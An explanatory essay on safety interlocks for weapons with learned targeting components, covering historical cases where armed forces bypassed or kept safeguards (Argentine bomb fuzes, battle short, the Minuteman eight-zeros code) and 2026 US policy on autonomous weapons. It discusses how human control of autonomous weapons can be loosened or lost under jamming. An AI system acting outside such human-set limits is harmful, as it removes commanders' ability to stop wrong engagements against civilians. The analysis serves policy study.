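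A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. A thermal camera might show that a plywood howitzer is cold, whereas another daylight camera would show the same convincing shape. But each extra check rejects some real targets. If two sensors each wrongly reject 5 per cent, and the weapon fires only when both agree, it loses nearly 10 per cent of its good shots. Zheng and colleagues propose that engineers write down the conditions under which a learned component's output is meant to be reliable, including sensor quality and environment. An interlock could block firing when those conditions aren't met, though it would also block good shots in bad weather.

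None of these experiments included an enemy. The guarantee for the car's monitor holds only if nobody feeds false signals to its lidar, and it covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. In war, *a* and *b* will differ from the values the designers measured. If a gun ignores anything below a certain speed, the enemy has a reason to send slower drones, and the interlock will block a correct engagement each time. With 90 correct proposals, 10 wrong ones and a wrong engagement that does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the onboard interlock does more harm than good once it blocks more than about 13 per cent of the correct shots. An army that measured 5 per cent before the war could pass that threshold without noticing unless it kept counting the shots its interlocks blocked.

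## Past cases of armed forces bypassing or keeping interlocks

During the 1982 Falklands War, British air defences made a safety interlock on Argentine bombs more of a handicap. The bombs' fuzes had an arming delay, which kept each bomb inert for a short time after release so that it could not explode right underneath the aircraft. The air defences forced pilots to fly very low, and many of their bombs failed to explode because they hit ships before the delay had run out.

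Cases like this can test the hypothesis that armed forces remove an interlock when it noticeably hinders a unit in every engagement, the accidents it prevents are rare, and that unit controls the switch. They keep it, under the same hypothesis, when it doesn't get in the way, when an outside authority owns it, or when a serious accident has reminded people what it is for. The older weapons and machines had no learned components, but their users also had to decide whether a safeguard was worth the disadvantage it caused them in a fight.

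### Bombs that hit ships and did not explode

A bomb with nothing to slow it keeps the aircraft's forward speed, so it lands almost directly below an aircraft that flies straight on. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released at a height of *h* metres falls for about 0.45√*h* seconds, which is 4.5 seconds from 100 metres and 2.5 seconds from 30. A hypothetical fuze that took three seconds to arm would do so before impact from 100 metres but not from 30. A pilot at 30 metres is also in the most danger from his own bomb, so the delay blocked most attacks at the heights where pilots most needed its protection.

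The US Department of the Navy's *Lessons of the Falklands* (1983) lists six British ships lost, two of them after missile hits. Another nine ships were hit by bombs that did not explode but could have destroyed them if they had. Argentine bombs therefore sank four ships and might have sunk as many as thirteen.

The website Weapons and Warfare counts 25 bombs that hit ships, of which 11 exploded. It is a weaker source, and seems to attribute the two ships destroyed by missiles to bombs. If its bomb count is right and the arming delay caused every failure, the interlock stopped 56 per cent of the bombs that hit from exploding. Sixteen aircraft dropped the 25 bombs. Argentina's commanders, though perhaps not its pilots, might have accepted working fuzes even if they meant losing all 16 aircraft to destroy perhaps several more warships.

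Pudduck, in *The Falklands*, the diary he kept as a naval constructor with the British fleet, describes how narrowly some ships escaped. A 1,000-pound bomb went right through the destroyer Glasgow. Another bomb missed an armed missile aboard Antrim by three feet. Two more did so much damage to the landing ship Sir Lancelot that Pudduck found it hard to believe they had not exploded. Aboard the frigate Antelope, a bomb that had failed to explode on impact went off while a team was trying to defuse it.

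Argentine pilots leaving at full speed could see little of what their bombs did. The British could count the unexploded bombs and had good reason to keep the number secret. On 21 May, Pudduck recorded anger aboard the carrier Hermes because the World Service news had announced that many bombs were failing. He assumed the broadcast had told Argentina that its fuzing was wrong. An interlock can therefore greatly reduce a weapon's effectiveness in every engagement, and the enemy may still see this more clearly than the side using it.

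The diary records that a bomb failed in HMS Glasgow on 12 May, two bombs sank HMS Coventry on 25 May, and bombs failed again in HMS Plymouth on 8 June. Whatever Argentina did to its fuzes in those four weeks did not solve the problem. Reader comments under *Falklands Part 16*, an article on a naval history blog, suggest that even the shortest delay the fuzes allowed was too long. American forces avoided the problem by fitting bombs with devices that slow their fall, which gives the fuze more time and lets the aircraft get further away. Accounts differ on whether Argentina lacked such devices or failed to use the ones it had. Either way, its air force could not remove this interlock simply by deciding to.

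### Battle short

Military equipment often shuts itself down before it burns out. A setting called battle short keeps it running anyway. The name comes from bridging, or shorting, electrical fuses before a fight. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for technicians, describes computers that keep running while they overheat, some with a horn to warn the crew.

A bypass can override some protections and leave others in place. The US Army manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* covers a generator that powers a radar system. With battle short on, the generator keeps running despite low oil pressure, overheating, a wrong voltage or a fault in battery charging, but it still shuts down if it is overloaded or its frequency is wrong. The manual gives no reason for the difference. One plausible reason is that overriding the last two protections would not help the crew fight, because an overload would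 soon stop the generator anyway and a wrong frequency could damage the radar.

Control signals normally turn the setting on during certain phases of the radar's operation. Crews may also turn it on by hand, but only for short periods. Another Army generator manual, *TM 9-6115-730-10*, requires the operator to start the set with battle short off, so a crew that leaves the bypass on must turn it off before the next start.

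According to *Battleshort brief discussion* (2020), a post on a personal blog, the captain of a nuclear-powered ship decides whether to turn off the reactor's automatic protection. A captain might do so before entering an area where damage is likely, because it could be too late once the ship has been hit. The crew would then have to prevent damage to the reactor core themselves.

The *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, a guide for US military programmes, requires designers to identify in advance which conditions battle short can safely override, and to prevent its accidental or unauthorised activation. After tests and training, the software must verify that every interlock is working again before normal operation resumes. That rule has no explicit provision for the return from battle, when a tired crew might be most likely to forget to restore the interlocks.

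These documents describe what crews may do. They contain no count of the ships that battle short saved or the generators it ruined, so we can't tell from them whether the bypass was worthwhile. They do show that armed forces plan for bypassing interlocks and limit which ones crews may bypass and for how long.

An important weakness of the comparison with weapons is that a crew that overrides a generator's protection risks its own generator and perhaps its members' lives, while overriding a drone's area limit puts other people at risk, such as civilians or a neighbouring unit. The drone crew therefore has less reason to be careful.

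### The code of eight zeros

A coded lock on a nuclear missile is a consent interlock, meant to stop the crew from launching without a genuine order. The missile will not launch until the crew enters a code, which a higher authority sends only with such an order.

Bruce Blair, who had served in launch crews for the US Air Force's Minuteman missiles, claimed that until 1977 the code for the missiles' locks was eight zeros and every crew knew it. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) begins with Blair asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, what state he had believed the locks were in. As the title suggests, Blair thought the civilians in charge had not known how the locks were set.

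The Air Force told Congress that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable or launch Minuteman missiles. Blair (2015) disputed this, citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 revision gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. A step for entering an unlock code first appears in a March 1978 revision. IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes* reports both sides of the dispute.

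The denial could still be true if the Air Force did not count a row of zeros as a code. But the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, recorded in its history for 1977 that it needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. As long as the code was kept there, the lock could not stop the people it was supposed to stop, whatever its digits were. Blair chose his extracts to win an argument, but he gave page references, and the command's historians were not writing to support him.

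The 1977 change came from an effort to save money, not from an accident. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two people on duty sleep. That weakened the two-person rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. A real code, sent from outside with the launch order, compensated for the weaker rule. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, and the Air Force had knowingly ignored it.

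The crews ignored the two-person rule, which made them lose sleep on every shift and relied entirely on their own conduct for enforcement. The new lock placed no noticeable burden on them, and they could not open it themselves. It also let the Air Force relax a rule that people disliked, which is a reason for keeping an interlock that the hypothesis omits.

By most accounts, the US Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles until the 1990s. It had the least reliable communications with its launch crews and held out against the locks longer than the other services. It argued that a submerged submarine might never receive the code, especially after an attack had destroyed the transmitters, and it relied instead on requiring several people aboard to act together. Critics of confining machine-learned targeting make the same argument about jamming. A launch centre on land has a fixed location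 and several ways to receive orders, so requiring a code there adds little risk of blocking an ordered launch.

### Hatches on two carriers

People tend to tell fewer stories about safeguards that last through a war than about those that fail. Pudduck's diary includes a story about one that lasted, although it concerns ships' hatches, which do not block firing. A closed watertight hatch slows the crew whenever they move about, but it may stop a damaged ship from flooding.

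The carrier Hermes kept every hatch fully fastened from Ascension Island onwards, both at action stations and during ordinary wartime watches. When the crew had to move to action stations, it opened hatches to let people through, which took less than eight minutes on average. If there was no time, people took cover where they were.

Invincible had a proportionately smaller crew. Its officers told Pudduck that with the ship closed up, the crew could not reach their stations quickly enough or fight damage properly. When enemy activity threatened, they left several large hatches open, and many off-duty sailors slept at their stations.

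Both carriers faced the same enemy in the same weeks, and both controlled their own hatches. The main difference Pudduck describes is how much closing them hurt readiness. Hermes had enough people and a routine that made the delay bearable, so its captain faced a less stark choice between safety and readiness. Two ships are very little evidence, and Pudduck reports no bomb hit on either, so his account doesn't show which choice was better.

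The US Army sent the first land-based Phalanx guns to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rocket and mortar fire. The guns fired shells that self-destruct. A shell has already missed by the time it destroys itself, so this interlock prevents almost no hits. The crew cannot switch it off from the firing position.

### Which conditions matter

The table sets the cases against the main parts of the hypothesis. Several entries are judgements.

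| Safeguard | Did users feel its cost? | Was the accident rare? | Could users change it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine bomb fuzes | Yes, but pilots could hardly see it | Not at low height | Only partly | Bombs still failed four weeks later |
| Generator protection | Yes, in combat | Unclear | Yes, under rules | Crews could bypass it briefly |
| Two-person rule for missiles | Yes, every shift | Yes | Yes | Crews ignored it |
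| Minuteman code before 1977 | No | Yes | Yes, the Air Force could | Stayed at zeros, by Blair's account |
| Minuteman code after 1977 | Hardly | Yes | No | Stayed in use |
| Hatches on Invincible | Yes | Not in battle | Yes | Crew left several open |
| Hatches on Hermes | Yes, but less | Not in battle | Yes | Crew kept them closed |
| Self-destructing shells | Hardly | No, any miss could fall on people | No | Stayed in use |

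The explanation that best fits these cases is whether users or their service could change the safeguard. Excluding the fuzes, where this is unclear, they could change five of the safeguards and loosened or bypassed four of those. They could not change the other two, and both stayed in place. With only seven cases, a pattern this neat would arise by chance one time in seven. The cases are also not a representative sample, because the eight zeros became famous for being outrageous and people rarely write about locks that worked.

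Armed forces can bypass an interlock before it has hindered them in combat, as the early Minuteman code shows. No Minuteman was ever fired in war, so no crew ever lost a shot to a missing code, but the fear of losing one seems to have been reason enough to bypass it. Blair (2014), discussing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, concluded that the "perceived need" for readily usable weapons had overridden concern for safety. An army could likewise drop an interlock because of what a jammer might do in the next war, before anyone has measured the effect.

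Outside ownership also protects an interlock less than the hypothesis assumes. A defence secretary formally had authority over the Minuteman locks throughout the period when, by Blair's account, the locks did nothing. An owner who cannot inspect the weapon must rely on the users' word. Even with formal reporting, people break rules. Blair cites a list, released under freedom of information law, of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, some of which were intentional violations of safety rules. The list does not show how many times people followed the rules, so it cannot be used to calculate a violation rate.

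None of these cases tests whether armed forces restore an interlock after a serious accident. The closest example is from 2003, when Patriot crews took their launchers off automatic fire after shooting down a British jet, though another friendly aircraft was lost ten days later. A near-accident can also prompt people to add an interlock. Blair describes Cold War incidents in which instruments suggested that a missile might be about to launch by itself. Security teams parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened. They improvised this interlock within hours, and nobody objected that it would also block a legitimate launch.

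A better test would sample weapons before they went to war, list every interlock on them, including the ones nobody argued about, and record which were still working a year later. It might also separate conditions that usually occur together, since the crew that an interlock hinders is often the crew that can switch it off.

### When one update changes every weapon

Argentina had to deal with its fuzes bomb by bomb, and the Strategic Air Command had to replace equipment in its launch centres. But an area limit in a drone's software may be a few numbers, which one update can change on every drone in the fleet. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with its own crew, and 5 per cent of crews would bypass the limit if they could. If each crew decides for itself, 950 drones keep the limit, but if headquarters decides for the whole fleet, either all 1,000 keep it or none do.

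Central control lets a headquarters tighten the limit as well as loosen it. If it learns of a dangerous flaw, it can tighten the limit overnight, which no air force could do with a stock of mechanical fuzes. If crews can't install their own software, they don't control the switch, just as crews didn't control the missile code after 1977. But the manufacturer may then control it, and a small company that depends on orders from front-line brigades may find it hard to refuse when they ask for a wider area.

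Some crews control an even weaker safeguard, such as the Azov unit's policy of leaving a Hornet drone's attack decision to the operator. This policy is more like the two-person rule than the coded lock. It may last as long as operators have time and a working link, which is when it hinders them least.

Operators can also disable an interlock unintentionally when they change software. The handbook describes a US Navy programme that left a file editor in a weapon system so that maintenance staff could install corrections. Sailors discovered the editor and used it to fix problems they were having. One of their fixes overrode a safety interlock, which made an accidental weapon launch possible. None occurred, but the handbook rates the potential as very high.

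Learned components make this more likely because developers retrain them often. If the same update carries a new recognition model and the area limit, any change made to handle a new decoy could alter the limit by mistake. The handbook requires a board to approve all software changes once a first version is fixed, with at least one member who can judge their effect on safety. A brigade whose enemy repaints its trucks every month will find this slow and will be tempted to bypass the board. Keeping the limit in a separate mechanism that recognition updates cannot change would remove much of the temptation, because the board could approve routine retraining faster and focus on the rare changes to the limit.

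## Current rules and the pressure to loosen them

The Pentagon issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and reissued them in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered another rewrite. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023 version, told reporters the same at the time, according to Breaking Defense.

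A government can loosen its control over weapons by approving the same weapon faster or by permitting one it used to restrict. Neither removes an interlock from a weapon. Removing one requires somebody to change the software or hardware, and a crew can disable one without any change in policy. These changes can happen separately, though news reports often treat them as one trend.

### Judgement, but no consent interlock

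The Department of Defense's current public directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Target lock counts as semi-autonomous because the definition expressly includes guidance that homes in on a selected target. Missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will find only the intended target.

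The 2023 text also clarifies that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. In *Noteworthy*, his annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) calls this the directive's most significant clarification. A drone with permission to attack any truck on a stretch of road would therefore be autonomous, even if a person had drawn the stretch on a map. The definition does not specify when a formation that has scattered stops being the one the operator selected.

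The directive requires designers to leave people able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force, whichever kind of weapon they are building. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. Judgement can also mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive therefore does not require a consent interlock, because a commander who chose the time and place, and understood what the weapon would attack there, could meet the requirement without seeing any target.

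Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

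The directive does not say how much a learned component must change before it needs a review, so a network that developers retrain every month for new camouflage might need one each time or never. The directive's testing rules require developers to show that they can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data, and require testers to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

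It is hard to tell whether the review has stopped or delayed any weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 that the United States was even developing lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The lost-communications rule has gone

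The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not previously selected. Critics of confinement have almost exactly this situation in mind.

The 2023 text omits the rule. It now mentions jamming only in the definition of a failure, where jamming is listed among the possible causes, along with spoofing and decoys.

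The practical change is smaller than it appears, because both the 2012 and 2023 texts allow onboard target selection after jamming with senior approval. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that did not meet the rule could still go to senior review. Under the 2023 text, a weapon avoids that review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review.

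Still, the old rule was easier to test. An engineer could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked an object nobody had marked. The new wording depends on what the designers and users intend. A drone like the Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but waits for its operator, might count as semi-autonomous even if only a software setting makes it wait. Regional commanders must ensure that nobody modifies or uses a weapon outside its approved category, but a crew could disobey that order.

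### Limits that a commander sets

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A jammed drone can't get instructions, so it has to break off once it reaches its limits.

The 2012 text mentioned only time. Because the current text adds area, Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But the commander sets both limits. An hour over an enemy depot would meet the requirement, and two days over a province might too, if the commander intended that.

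The directive also does not specify what should enforce the box. A simple mechanism separate from the learned component would comply, but so might an instruction to the software that flies the mission, provided that tests gave "sufficient confidence" in it. Scharre describes that phrase as softer than the 2012 text's "ensure". The directive therefore allows confinement as engineers understand it, but does not require it.

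| Safeguard | What the 2023 text requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Nothing, for an autonomous weapon that has passed review | Whether a person approves any particular attack |
| Time limit | Engagements end within the intended time | How long that is |
| Area limit | Engagements stay within the intended area | How large it is and what enforces it |
| Speed, height and similar limits | Any "relevant" constraints | Which ones are relevant |
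| Switching functions off | Clear procedures for trained operators | What happens if the link is down |
| Protection against tampering | "Appropriate" mechanisms | How hard they are to bypass |
| Lost link | No separate rule | Whether to continue, wait or abort within the limits |

The directive also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. A person cannot deactivate a drone that receives no signals, so the drone would need a way to deactivate itself.

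The directive supports the critics on one point. Its definition of failure states that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It calls instead for an acceptable level of unintended engagements while the weapon still achieves its mission. Like the break-even rule, this weighs good shots lost against bad shots avoided, but the directive gives no number for what is acceptable.

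### When a ship or base may defend itself

Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases do not need the senior review when they are used against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. The site or platform must have people at it, the targets must be equipment, such as missiles, aircraft or vehicles, and an operator must be able to stop the weapon. Phalanx in automatic mode and C-RAM both seem to qualify easily.

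Critics who cite a missile seconds from impact are therefore arguing for something American policy has allowed since 2012. Their complaint would be stronger against a law or contract that required a person to approve every shot.

Scharre points out that the 2023 text widened the exemption in two ways. The defensive weapon no longer has to be at the site it protects. Supervised weapons may also defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels without the special review, even if the attack is neither sudden nor massed.

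Both changes make supervision more dependent on a communications link. A soldier standing next to a gun can cut its power if it starts firing at the wrong thing, but a supervisor elsewhere has to send it a signal. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. If jamming cuts off a distant supervisor, the weapon loses the safeguard that justified its exemption. No clause specifically requires the weapon to stop firing when that happens.

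### What a waiver removes

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 text lists four, joined by "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can make the request alone.

Under the old waiver, the legal review could not be waived. The new waiver paragraph drops that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, still requires the services to have each weapon legally reviewed. The new waiver also leaves in place the requirements for testing, human judgement and limits on time and area.

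A waiver therefore speeds up approval and leaves the weapon's interlocks in place, but it removes a check by senior officials that the limits exist and work. An army in a hurry could field a weapon with a badly designed area limit and discover the flaw only after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

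### April to July 2026

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates each action. It predicts a move towards systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

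If a person monitored actions instead of initiating them, the consent interlock would become a veto, and the system could act unless the person stopped it. But the passage comes from a chapter on the future, and "may require" is a prediction that neither approves a weapon nor amends Directive 3000.09. The same doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

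A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The statement is about current technology, so it is compatible with a doctrine about the future. It is also compatible with Phalanx, which selects and fires by itself in automatic mode, if the official meant only learned components and did not count hand-written rules as AI.

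On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews of it after that. The previous revision had taken more than ten years.

The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention lost links, consent or the senior review, so an update could comply with it and either loosen the 2023 text or leave the main rules unchanged. A July article in Just Security argued for a milder course, updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

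One clause bears more directly on interlocks. It requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is evidently a response to the dispute with Anthropic. A manufacturer can still build in an area limit that the Pentagon has approved. But safeguards last longer when their users cannot change them, and the clause prevents a manufacturer from keeping control of that limit against the government's wishes.

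A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also raised a danger that the argument about jamming usually leaves out. An enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American bases, so that the host government restricts or expels American forces.

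If that is realistic, a wrong engagement does more damage, because an air force could lose the use of a runway over the deaths of one family. The letter gives no evidence that anyone has tried this. One of its six questions, with answers due by 26 June, is whether the Pentagon has studied the possibility.

A Senate committee tried to write some of the rules into the annual defence bill. NOTUS reports that the bill would restrict the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what that judgement would involve. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. Incident reports could eventually provide some of the missing numbers on wrong engagements, but the committee's approval does not make the bill law.

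### Whether the rewrite exists

The ninety days from 5 June ended on 3 September 2026. By early December, no reliable public source had confirmed that the Pentagon had issued a revised directive, so nobody outside the government can say whether its rules on jamming or human judgement have changed. The 2023 version remains the latest public text.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Keeping a revision from Congress would be harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describing the change and giving the reasons. If the revision was signed on the last permitted day, the committees should have been notified by early October.

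If a new text appears, the most informative parts will be the limits on time and area, the wording on modes of operation, and the list of exemptions. A new exemption for drones that hunt vehicles under jamming would loosen the policy, while shorter deadlines for the three reviewers would only speed up approval. Neither change would affect a drone already in service until someone changed its software.

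### Treating delay as a danger

Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

The memorandum tells commanders to weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may give interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

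The memorandum speeds up approval. According to the department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, it does not change the rules on using these weapons or authorise compromises on safety. Many of the weapons probably never needed the senior review, because Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences as well as jammers and other non-lethal electronic weapons aimed at equipment.

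Whether delay costs more than the review saves depends on how often a base is attacked. Suppose that a review takes 60 days and that the new weapon would prevent one damaging attack every 2,000 days. Waiting then costs 0.03 attacks on average. If one weapon in 20 has a fault that would cause a wrong engagement, and the review catches it, the review prevents 0.05 wrong engagements. It is worthwhile if a wrong engagement does more than 0.6 times as much harm as an attack. (All these figures are invented.)

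| How often the weapon would prevent an attack | 60-day review pays above | 10-day review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 2,000 days | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Once a week | 171 | 29 |

At a base in a war zone, even the short review may not be worth the wait, and an interim approval makes sense. The long review may well be worth it at a quiet base in the United States that shares its airspace with airliners and private aircraft. A shorter review is easier to justify if it catches the same faults. If a ten-day review catches only a fifth as many faults, the first threshold in the right-hand column rises from 0.1 to 0.5, nearly as high as for the long review.

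Learned components make the ban on repeated reviews harder to apply. If a gun turret passes its safety review and its maker then installs a retrained network that recognises smaller drones, someone must decide whether that is a material change. If separate mechanisms limit where the barrel points, reviewers need to test only the network, so confinement could get a weapon to its users sooner.

On 5 November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance that tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections mostly concern which lawyers handle the reviews. An official who refuses a request must explain the refusal in writing and report it to the task force, but the public accounts describe no similar reporting requirement for an official who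 approves a weapon too soon. Over time, this difference could make officials more willing to approve weapons, even though the safety standard has not changed.

### A command built for speed

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep up with new technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

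The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October, according to a memorandum of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. According to the memorandum, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate.

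The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It does not authorize weapons to choose their own targets. A command with that mission could still resent an interlock that blocks good shots, because the wasted drones would appear in its own accounts, while a wrong engagement might harm a neighbouring unit or an ally.

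For now, the command could not approve its own autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, because the three reviewers hold posts outside the command. That would change if the revised directive, or a delegation from the secretary, gave the command the reviewers' job.

The main American steps of 2026 differ in what they change.

| Step | Faster approval | Looser policy on force | Removes an interlock |
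|---|---|---|---|
| April targeting doctrine | No | Predicts it, but grants no permission | No |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, as an aim | Possible, depending on the revised directive | No |
| Counter-drone memorandum | Yes | No, according to the department | No |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Yes, as an aim | Not in its stated mission | No |

### Ukraine, Russia and the absence of a treaty

Ukraine's and Russia's official rules are harder to establish, and most of the public evidence is about what their forces do. The Azov officer whose crews fly the Hornet said his unit's policy is that an operator decides on each attack. He might have cited a national rule on this if one existed, so his statement is weak evidence that there is none. Mykhailo Fedorov's remarks about testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea suggest that Ukrainian officials allowed at least a trial. C4ISRNET also lists a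 report that a former Ukrainian defence minister has started a "Manhattan Project" for killer robots, but a former minister's project is not government policy.

If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia, Russian commanders have let software pick the final target. Under the American definitions, that drone would be autonomous if its crew chose only the general area, and probably semi-autonomous if they chose the petrol station and the software aimed at part of it. It is not clear from the attack whether a written Russian rule allowed either use.

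No treaty specifically bans such weapons. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, in a forum where a single objection can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want a ban, which the United States does not support.

In Ukraine, practice may already have gone beyond policy, if unit rules are all that keep operators in charge of each attack. In the United States, doctrine anticipates completely autonomous systems, but the Pentagon denies that its AI selects or strikes targets by itself.
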